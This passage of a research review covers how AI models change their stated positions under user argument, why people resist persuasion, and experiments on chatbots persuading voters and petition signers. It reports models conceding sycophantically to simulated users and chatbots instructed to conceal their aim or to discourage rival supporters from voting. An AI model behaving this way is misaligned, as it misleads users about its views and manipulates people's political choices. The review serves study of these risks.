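The lean also depended on training. The researchers trained two copies of each of two Qwen models on the same 52,304 encyclopedia topics, one copy on text from Wikipedia and the other on text from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Grok's developer, xAI. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the left-wing advantage was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 8.6 and 0.1 points. The training changed the models' weights, which a user can't do in a chat, so it affected every later conversation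 with that copy. Neither copy is Grok, so the experiment doesn't show how Grok treats left- and right-wing users.

### Arguments without a user pressing them

Models also change their stance when they read arguments without an opponent trying to win the debate. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 public controversies from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand arguments written by people. They worded each question neutrally, so the model had no user's opinion to agree with, and varied the arguments that came with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku began evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against.

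The models' answers didn't depend only on the number of arguments on each side. Llama 3.1 405B always criticised the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. Including a single argument in favour alongside the critical ones cut the share of critical answers to 6.7%. A few results are odd, such as the smaller Llama 3.1 8B becoming 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against one.

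Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on abortion in 38% of trials and on gun control in 83%. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even if there were equal numbers for each side. But in 39% of model-issue pairs, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments.

Reading long texts can change a model's stated opinions without any obvious argument. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* had models read political books and documents, up to 80,000 words at a time, then answer survey questions. Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, the figures were 10.8% and 1.7%, possibly because they collected short excerpts and summaries and so read less of the original text.

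In a smaller follow-up, the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still shifted on 90% of questions after reading the conservative texts, as it had with nothing removed. Texts this long may still have contained other relevant sentences, but the result suggests that a book's general outlook can shift a model's opinions without giving a particular reason. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found a similar effect on a much smaller scale, with politically loaded terms, slanted premises and a stated ideology each shifting the positions of ten models.

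Direct argument had a larger effect than reading. After ten rounds of debate with another AI, GPT-5 changed its answer on 54.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on 24.9%. The reading test used different questions, and the researchers had chosen unsafe requests on which the two AIs disagreed.

### Simulated users and AI judges

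Nearly all these numbers depend on one LLM to play the user and another to decide who won. Nogueira and colleagues checked how much the choice of LLM mattered. When they ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdicts agreed in 79% of cases. When different LLMs played the user, the verdicts agreed about 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from randomness in the conversations. Four AI judges all agreed on 70% of a sample of transcripts. These errors largely average out over 38 topics.

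AI judges that agree with each other could still be wrong, because they might all mistake politeness for consent. Qwen3.5 also judged its own transcripts as well as the other models', and Opus 4.6 was both the simulated user and one of the models tested. Elbouanani and colleagues didn't let models judge themselves, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On whether a reply adopted the user's argument, the judges scored 93.5 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

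The bigger worry is that the simulated users won acceptance more than twice as often overall as the real Debate.org writers. The combinations of political outlook and debating profile that did well among simulated users also did well among the real writers, with a correlation of 0.94 across 26 combinations. Simulated users therefore look useful for comparing which kinds of argument succeed, and possibly which models are firmer, but a figure such as 79% shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how often ordinary people would persuade a chatbot.

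### When giving way is open-mindedness

A model should sometimes yield to argument, since one that never changed its answer would be dogmatic. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) takes this view of opinion questions and records whether positions change without scoring the change as right or wrong. Triedman and Shmatikov call any model that arguments can sway "open-minded", and they also decline to say how much open-mindedness is desirable. A change of answer is easier to judge on factual questions. Huang and colleagues' messages all argued for wrong answers, so every model they persuaded had made a mistake.

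A model that changes its verdict on a quarrel because the user was involved in it is being sycophantic, while one that changes its verdict because of a consideration it had overlooked seems open-minded. Most arguments about abortion already appear many times in an LLM's training text, though, so five more turns of them from one user should have little effect on its opinion. Conceding to both sides in turn therefore suggests sycophancy.

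Yielding to an argument may sometimes be reasonable. Many default answers don't come from weighing arguments, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's even split on statues didn't reflect a considered view. A model without a considered view has little reason to resist the only arguments it is given. Stronger arguers also had more success against established positions, which suggests that the quality of an argument has some effect. But a weak arguer still won 59% of the time, which is too often if models yield only to good arguments.

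AI models may sometimes appear to yield when they are only being polite. *FIGS* distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. For example, a chatbot can say that a parent's fear about vaccine side effects is understandable and still maintain that the vaccine is safe. A judge who looks only for warm or conciliatory language could easily record this as a concession.

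### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly from early 2026 or before. *Pander Score* (2026) has results for flagship models as of August 2026. It measures how far a model's endorsement of a claim rises with the user's apparent belief in it, so a score of zero means the user's belief makes no difference. When users asked questions, Claude Fable 5 scored +1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Muse Spark 1.1 scored +5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both scored +7, Grok 4.6 scored +14, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored +16, and GLM-5.2 scored +28.

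The scores rose when users gave the models a task instead of asking a question. Fable 5 reached +19, Gemini 3.7 Flash +65 and GLM-5.2 +70. Some of this increase may come from the models following instructions, since a user who asks for a speech against a policy presumably wants one.

These scores measure how models respond to what the user seems to believe, and a model that ignores a user's opinion might still change its answer after five turns of argument. The closest evidence on how a recent model handles sustained argument comes from Siahkamari and colleagues' debates between AIs about climate change, in which GPT-6 Luna hardly changed its position. Those debates covered only one topic and involved no human user, and even the older models were already mostly firm on climate change.

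## Why do people rarely change their minds in an argument?

Most models gave way when a simulated user argued with them for five turns. People rarely do, even when the arguments are good, and researchers disagree about why. Some psychologists think people protect their opinions by judging unwelcome evidence unfairly. Some political scientists think people respond to evidence in a fairly ordinary way, but are too confident at first for one argument to change their minds, or have already heard it. A better-informed chatbot won't change many minds if people reject good arguments because they are unwelcome, but it might if people have never heard them.

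### Motivated reasoning

Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist, set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). When people want to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one, they search their memory selectively and apply standards of evidence that favor it. But Kunda argued that they can't believe whatever they like, because they still need a case that looks reasonable to them. In one of her earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, and men showed no such difference.

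In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students, half supporters and half opponents of the death penalty, two invented studies to read. One found that the penalty deterred murder and the other found that it didn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers swapped which method went with which result. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, both sides said that their opinions had become more extreme.

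The polarisation finding is the weakest part of the experiment because it relies on students' own estimates of how far their opinions had moved. When Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared ratings from before and after similar reading, they found little sign of the polarisation that students reported. Later research has given more support to the finding that students' judgments of quality were biased.

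In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge asked participants to be even-handed while reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments and used the time to think of objections, which is called counterarguing. People who held strong opinions or knew a lot about politics did this most, presumably because they had more objections to hand. So people who resist an argument may have read it more carefully than the ones they liked.

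### Identity and moral conviction

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks people often hold on to an opinion to protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they could lose friends over the wrong one. On this view, a person can benefit from being good at defending a mistake. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) by giving 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did much better if the right answer suited their politics than if it didn't. Numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed with each other more than less numerate ones did.

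Changing one's mind can also threaten a person's self-image, even when no group is involved. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, point out that changing one's mind means admitting an error, and that people dislike feeling open to manipulation. Condemning someone for their opinion probably makes both problems worse. Kalla and Broockman give the example of Hillary Clinton's 2016 remark that many Trump supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables", which the Trump campaign repeated in its own advertisements.

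The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that an opinion is a matter of right and wrong. Someone can be certain about a tax policy and care about it a great deal without seeing it as a moral issue. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from anyone who disagreed. Groups with opposing convictions were less cooperative and found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling the dispute. These results held after allowing for other measures of how strong the opinion was.

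The experiments measured how people treat opponents, not whether arguments change their minds. But a sound argument might fail with someone who holds a view out of moral conviction, because it may not address their reason for holding it. Someone who supports the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it has no particular reason to change sides on learning that it doesn't deter murder.

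### Moving without changing sides

Alexander Coppock, a political scientist, thinks researchers have exaggerated how much people resist persuasion. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he reanalysed many survey experiments and found that people who read information in favour of a policy usually moved slightly towards it. Supporters and opponents moved by similar amounts, so they disagreed about as much as before.

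Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how someone can accept an argument without changing sides. Suppose a person is 90% sure that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. They then read a study whose result would be twice as likely if they were wrong. Their odds of being right start at 9 to 1, and the study halves them:

9/1 × 1/2 = 9/2

9 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 0.82

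Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim and reads a study that should halve the odds they give it. If they give the study the weight it deserves, they will still be about 82% sure, and so still on the same side. A second study of the same strength would take them to 69%, a third to 53%, and a fourth to 36%, which is finally below half. Someone who began at 99% would need seven. The studies also have to be independent, since a fourth that reanalysed the data from the first would add little.

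Now suppose a neighbour is only 10% sure that the minimum wage destroys jobs. The same study lowers that to about 5%. Both people have accepted the evidence and moved in the same direction, but they are still about 77 points apart, compared with 80 before. Coppock found roughly this pattern.

The calculation depends on the reader trusting the study. If they think its author would have reported the same result whatever the facts, the result is equally likely whether they are right or wrong, so they should stay at 90%. A confident person also has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts them, just as a physicist would suspect an experiment in which something travelled faster than light. The biased ratings in the death penalty experiment could therefore reflect motivated reasoning or ordinary caution, and it's hard to tell which from the ratings alone.

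The two accounts do differ on whether unwelcome evidence pushes people further away. Simple updating predicts that it shouldn't. Guess and Coppock tested this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which included a new version of the death penalty experiment with the evidence randomly assigned. They found no sign of people moving away from the evidence. This supports Coppock's account, although it doesn't explain how people became 90% sure in the first place. Some may have become that sure through motivated reasoning, or by hearing only one side.

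### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For about a decade, many people believed that correcting someone's mistaken political beliefs tended to strengthen those beliefs. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Nyhan and Reifler had students read mock news articles. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion in 2003. Some students also read a correction, which made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. But in the paper's second study, which used somewhat different wording, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole.

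The effect became famous anyway. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how the idea that evidence can't persuade people influenced academic research and public debate.

Wood and Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised issues where they most expected the effect to appear. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts, including facts that were awkward for their own side.

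The two teams later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), in which Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people corrections of claims that Donald Trump had made. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. People can accept a correction without changing the opinion it was meant to change. This is probably a bigger obstacle than backfire for an AI that argues mostly with facts.

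### What happens when a campaign calls

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online surveys, where people had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. Political campaigns are a harder test. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined nine new studies with 40 field experiments, which assign contact at random while people go about their ordinary lives. In the new studies, canvassers from a national organisation asked people at their doors which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it.

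In the last two months before an American general election, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic figure is one in 175. A vote records only which candidate someone chose, so these figures would mostly miss a voter who went from 90% to 82% sure of their choice.

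Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where voters can't rely on party labels. They also had an effect in general elections when they contacted voters months ahead and researchers measured the result immediately. That early effect averaged about 3 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 5.0) when one unusually imprecise study was left out. In the few cases where researchers checked again later, the effect had faded by election day.

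Kalla and Broockman have two explanations for the zero effect. By November, voters have already heard all the information they care to retain, and most can simply follow their party. Primaries don't help separate the two explanations, because they lack party labels and usually get less coverage too. Timing within general elections is more informative. Candidates also have party labels in the spring, yet contact had some effect then, so party loyalty can't be the only reason it failed in the autumn. Voters had heard much more by then. The early effect may even have faded partly because the control group heard the same arguments from the news, although the people contacted may also just have forgotten.

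### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a longer kind of doorstep conversation, in which the canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without criticising. It first became famous when the journal *Science* retracted a 2014 study by LaCour and Green that had reported large effects on support for same-sex marriage. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the approach properly with 501 voters in Miami. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether this helped them understand the lives of transgender people. A control group talked about recycling.

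Treated voters' feelings towards transgender people became about ten points warmer than the control group's on a scale from 0 to 100, and their acceptance was still higher three months later. Their support for a law against discrimination was no different from the control group's after three days or three weeks. After six weeks, when the survey began to explain the word "transgender", they were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. They stayed more supportive than the control group after watching an advertisement against such laws.

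The first of three larger experiments in 2019 helps to show which part of the conversation mattered. All the canvassers gave voters the same arguments about unauthorised immigrants, but only some also exchanged personal stories and listened without judgment. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations that included the stories and listening reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 SD for at least four months. The other two experiments concerned transgender people and found effects of 0.08 SD, and 0.04 SD when the canvassers telephoned. If the SD is 30 points, as in the invented example about the voting age, 0.08 SD is only 2.4 points. The effects are durable but small, and probably well below the ten points in Miami.

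Kalla and Broockman think the stories worked by making people less defensive. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but has no equally obvious reply to someone's account of their own life. This explanation fits motivated reasoning well, since the same arguments failed until the conversation became less threatening. But a story also tells the voter something new, and the experiments couldn't isolate the mechanism. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), by the same researchers, separated three storytelling strategies and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. That result makes the new information look somewhat more important.

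### People who ask to be argued with

On r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers later planted their AI accounts, people who post an opinion must explain their reasons, accept that they might be wrong, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected over 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015. Even there, about 70% of active discussions ended without a delta from the person who had started them. (An active discussion was one with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the original poster.)

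A 30% success rate is high compared with campaign contact, but the two figures measure different things. The posters had volunteered, and several people argued with each of them. A delta can also mark a fairly small change, one that would not affect how someone votes.

Arguing for longer rarely worked. In 129 exchanges where a challenger replied to the poster six or more times, there were no deltas. Exchanges that reach a sixth reply are mostly those where the first five failed, so this doesn't show that persistence puts people off. The models in the simulated debates, by contrast, conceded more as the turns went on.

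Several of the other patterns suggest that new arguments matter. Posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, but the number of challengers doesn't seem to be the only reason. Within a single line of argument, one challenger did better than several with the same number of replies. Successful replies also shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post than unsuccessful ones on a similar theme, and they contained more links to evidence. In one pair of replies to someone who wanted to abolish speed limits, the first raised problems for insurers and courts. The second, which won the delta, described coming up behind a driver doing 40 miles an hour while driving at 65, with barely time to react.

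Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the changes, and successful replies were also longer. Human judges who were shown two posts did no better than chance at picking which author would be open to persuasion.

### What a well-informed AI should be able to do

People may keep their opinion after an argument because they resisted the argument, or because it contained nothing new to them. These explanations lead to different predictions about how persuasive a very knowledgeable AI would be.

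If people rarely change their minds mainly because they resist persuasion, more facts should mostly prompt more counterarguments. The AI should do worst with people who know a lot about politics, and on subjects tied to party or morality. Its manner would matter more than its knowledge, so a chatbot might have an advantage simply because it is patient and never sneers.

If people mostly haven't heard the relevant arguments, a persuader's knowledge should help a lot. Unlike a canvasser with a script, a chatbot can answer the exact reason someone gives for their opinion. It should have its largest effects on beliefs that rest on a specific claim that nobody around the person has ever answered, such as a detail in a conspiracy theory. It should have much less effect on how people plan to vote in late October before a presidential election. Bayes' rule also implies that even a new and excellent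 argument will usually leave a confident person on the same side, and that an argument from a distrusted source may have no effect.

*Just the Facts* (2026) has some evidence from people who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. Of those whose belief fell, 584 explained what they had found persuasive. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic tailored to them, and far less often the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Another 474, whose belief hadn't fallen, explained what they thought was wrong with the AI's comments. They complained of thin evidence and a lack of depth, and some thought the AI was biased or untrustworthy.

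This seems to support the idea that people hadn't encountered the arguments before, but not strongly. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and "the evidence was good" is a more flattering explanation than most. Someone using motivated reasoning would also say that the evidence was thin. Unfamiliarity with the arguments and motivated reasoning can also occur together. Among people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% still criticised the AI's comments, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further.

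### Arguing back less against an AI

People may also resist an AI less than a person making the same argument. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. An LLM wrote the replies in both groups, with instructions to argue against whatever the participant had first said, so any difference between the groups had to come from who participants believed they were talking to.

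Participants who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people come up with new reasons for what they already think, which strengthens the opinion. His essay doesn't give the size of these effects.

People seem to have argued less with AI because they saw no point in it. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, and don't bother trying when they think they can't. The belief that AI won't budge is mostly wrong for the models in the simulated debates, many of which would have conceded within a few turns.

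To test the explanation, Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Participants then argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. These results make a good case that arguing back is part of the mechanism, although telling people that an AI can be persuaded may also make it seem less authoritative.

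The diet game had two of the features that should remove an AI's advantage. The agents posed as students, and players earned a point for every person they converted. Tomaino's results suggest that the game was a poor test of how persuasive an AI would be if people knew it was an AI, but they don't explain why the agents did worse than real students.

Research on labels has produced mixed results. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* covers experiments by Lu and Tormala, who found that people were more receptive to a message from the other side if they believed an AI had written it. Tormala's explanation is that people assume a human opponent is biased and trying to win, but see AI as better informed and more objective. That advantage should apply to a one-way message, but Tomaino found none there. The results may differ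 because people can be willing to hear an argument out without being persuaded by it.

A label may also matter less when the argument contains a lot of relevant evidence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Compared with a belief about a government plot, a preference for morning exercise is easier to defend by thinking of another reason for it, and people lose less by giving it up. Tomaino's results may therefore not carry over to opinions that people have strong motives to protect.

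## How far can one conversation with an AI move a person?

In large survey experiments, conversations of less than ten minutes have moved political opinions by about 1 to 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shifts were smallest in an American presidential race and much larger on subjects that people had heard less about. Researchers nearly always took the final rating right after the conversation, so they know much less about how long the shifts last.

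### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and picked the policy issue that mattered most to them. Half of the Americans picked a personal quality, such as integrity, instead. A bot that knew their answers then argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had told them it was neutral.

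None of these three experiments included a neutral conversation, so the main result is the difference between people who talked to one candidate's bot and people who talked to the other's.

| Election | Participants | Gap on the 0–100 scale (95% interval) | Extra share choosing a candidate after talking to that candidate's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
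| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The last column compares each candidate's bot with the rival bot, in percentage points. The Canadian and Polish effects are for the standard version of the bot, which 766 Canadians and 523 Poles talked to.

Each gap is the sum of two movements in opposite directions. In Canada, the bots moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, each bot moved people 5.2 points. The American gap of 2.9 points averages about 1.4 per bot. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the paper's referees, put the effect of a conversation at 2 to 3 points and say this is larger than the average effect of political advertising. But studies of advertising normally compare people who saw an advert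 with people who didn't, so 1.4 points is the fairer comparison.

In the United States, the pro-Harris bot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump bot raised Trump's share by 1.4, although the margins of error overlap. Conversations about policy produced a gap of about 3.8 points on the scale, compared with about 2 for conversations about personal qualities.

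The bots also had instructions to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's. In the American experiment, Harris supporters rated themselves 2.4 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Harris bot, and Trump supporters 2.6 points more likely after talking to the pro-Trump bot. Neither bot had a detectable effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote. In Canada and Poland, the results on turnout were mostly unclear, partly because many participants had already rated themselves certain to vote.

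### Why Americans moved less

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that further facts had little effect. A referee suggests that a two-party system may also matter.

A fourth experiment supports the first explanation. Lin and colleagues asked 501 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and this time some of them had a control conversation. Strong opponents who talked to a bot in favour ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who talked to a bot against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive. Among people with less extreme views, support differed by 22.7 points depending on which bot they talked to. These groups were small, and the 14.8-point estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.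 Still, chatbots can clearly change Americans' views, so the Harris and Trump result probably had more to do with that race than with the country.

Facts also seem to have mattered. When Lin and colleagues told the bots not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. One would expect this if many people hadn't heard the arguments before. However, the instructions also forbade rational argument and critical thinking, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing", so the bots may have become worse at arguing in general. Telling the Polish bot not to personalise its arguments made no detectable difference.

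### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. The researchers estimate that about a third of the immediate effect on candidate preference remained, based on how far each person had moved from their starting point right after the conversation and at the follow-up.

A careless first answer can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a voter whose real position is 60 carelessly answers 50 before the conversation, then answers 60 afterwards and 60 again a month later. The bot had no effect on this voter, but the method records a ten-point shift that didn't fade. Lin and colleagues adjust for the first answer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simulations they use to justify the method don't include careless first answers.

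Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. By then the gap was about a quarter of its original size, or roughly 0.75 of a point, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On vote choice, people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, almost the whole of the original effect, while the pro-Trump bot's effect on choosing Trump had vanished. It would be strange for the two bots to differ this much, so chance is probably responsible for some of the difference.

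Some of the American shift may well have lasted, but this experiment can't show how much. The follow-up covered only the American election, though the larger shifts in Canada and Poland would have been easier to track.

### Chatbots and a campaign video

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared political adverts with chatbots running on some of the most capable models of late 2025. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. On immigration, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a human advocate make the same case in a 30-to-60-second video, and a placebo group watched a non-political one. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against raising it from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

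The minimum-wage video failed to load, so the researchers added the participants who saw a blank page to the placebo group. They took the human figure from one of their earlier studies instead and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The effects in the table are percentage-point increases over the placebo group in the share of people taking the side argued for.

| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
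|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate's video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage video's effect was 9.7 points before the adjustment, so the size of the chatbots' lead on that issue depends a lot on the adjustment. The immigration comparison is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random to the video or the chatbots. The chatbots averaged 20.3 points, about one and a half times the video's effect. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, perhaps four times what an advocate can say in a minute, and could answer objections, so the result doesn't show that the models argue better than the advocate. It is still useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats.

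In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and mostly newer models. Everyone had to take a side at the start, with no neutral option, and the chatbot always argued for the other side. After talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5, opponents of the two policies were 26 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to end up supporting them. The figure for Grok 4 was 17 points. These figures measure people changing sides, not an average shift on a scale. Many may have moved only slightly, though, since even people with no real opinion had to pick a side at first.

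The models had smaller effects, of 8 to 12 points, when they argued against the policies to people who supported them. The researchers can't tell whether the models argue better for liberal positions or opponents of the policies were easier to persuade, because participants' opinions determined which side they heard.

Claude models had the largest average effects in both experiments, and Grok was at or near the bottom. On the minimum wage in November, the effect was 16.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7 for Grok 4, a difference too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 (14.5) and Gemini 3 (13.6) were too close to rank. The new Claude model did only slightly better than its predecessor had in August, so the experiments don't show much improvement from one generation to the next.

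Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to rely on information worked no better overall than telling it to persuade. The instruction seemed to help Claude a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Canadian and Polish results, because taking facts away from a bot could make it less persuasive even if asking for more of them doesn't help.

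### Signing a real petition

Signing a petition takes more commitment than changing a rating, because the signer must give at least a name and an email address. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They used real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their details, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

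The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. The control group heard nothing about the petition during their conversation, so these effects include any effect of simply learning about the cause.

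The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue had the largest effect on their support for the petition and the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

Across the eight strategies, effects on support and effects on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. They may be right, but eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for factual arguments is better evidence for their conclusion,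 particularly because facts had no advantage in getting people to sign in the first experiment either.

The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with their American bots, which shifted preferences most among people who opposed the bot's side but raised turnout intentions only among those who already supported it. So a chatbot might get thousands of people to sign a petition while changing very few minds about its subject.

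### When people move during a conversation

All these experiments compare ratings from before and after the conversation. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5, usually over four turns. One of the claims was that social media are making people stupid.

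The researchers used a statistical method to sort 84 of these conversations into two groups. The 44 people in the first group hardly moved, ending up about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on average, while the 40 in the second ended up about 44 points closer. Most of the second group's movement came early, and people then drifted partway back before settling. The average shift across all 84 people was about 23 points, but few people in either group moved by close to that amount.

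The method would split any set of conversations into groups, so there may not be two distinct kinds of people. Rating the same claim after every message could also have affected people's answers. The control group, which discussed an unrelated topic, seems to have had only nine people, judging by the totals for the other groups. But if the early jump and partial return appear again in a larger sample, they would suggest that the first few messages matter most and that some of the effect can start to fade before the conversation ends.

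### Why the small debates found so little

Part of the disagreement comes from how Jiang and colleagues measured change in their debates with GPT-4o. If we count only movement towards the chatbot, their figures imply a shift of at least 0.56 points on a five-point scale. The scale has four steps, so this is about 14 points out of 100, more than either bot produced in Canada. The estimate is rough, but it certainly isn't evidence that people's opinions stayed the same.

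Their control group also read a counterargument, so their comparison left out part of the effect that a comparison with a placebo video or a conversation about recycling would include.

Sample size matters too. Lin and colleagues measured the American gap to within about 0.9 points either way. The same design with only the 266 people in Jiang and colleagues' experiment would have had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and would often have missed a 2.9-point gap. With the 51 students who played the diet game against agents, the margin would have been nearly 6 points.

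The chatbots also had different goals. GPT-4o was allowed to change its stance, and the agents in the diet game were told to seek agreement, while the bots in the larger experiments only had to persuade. Detailed advice on how to persuade doesn't seem necessary. In Poland, a bot told only which candidate to promote did about as well as one with careful instructions, although the margin of error was wide.

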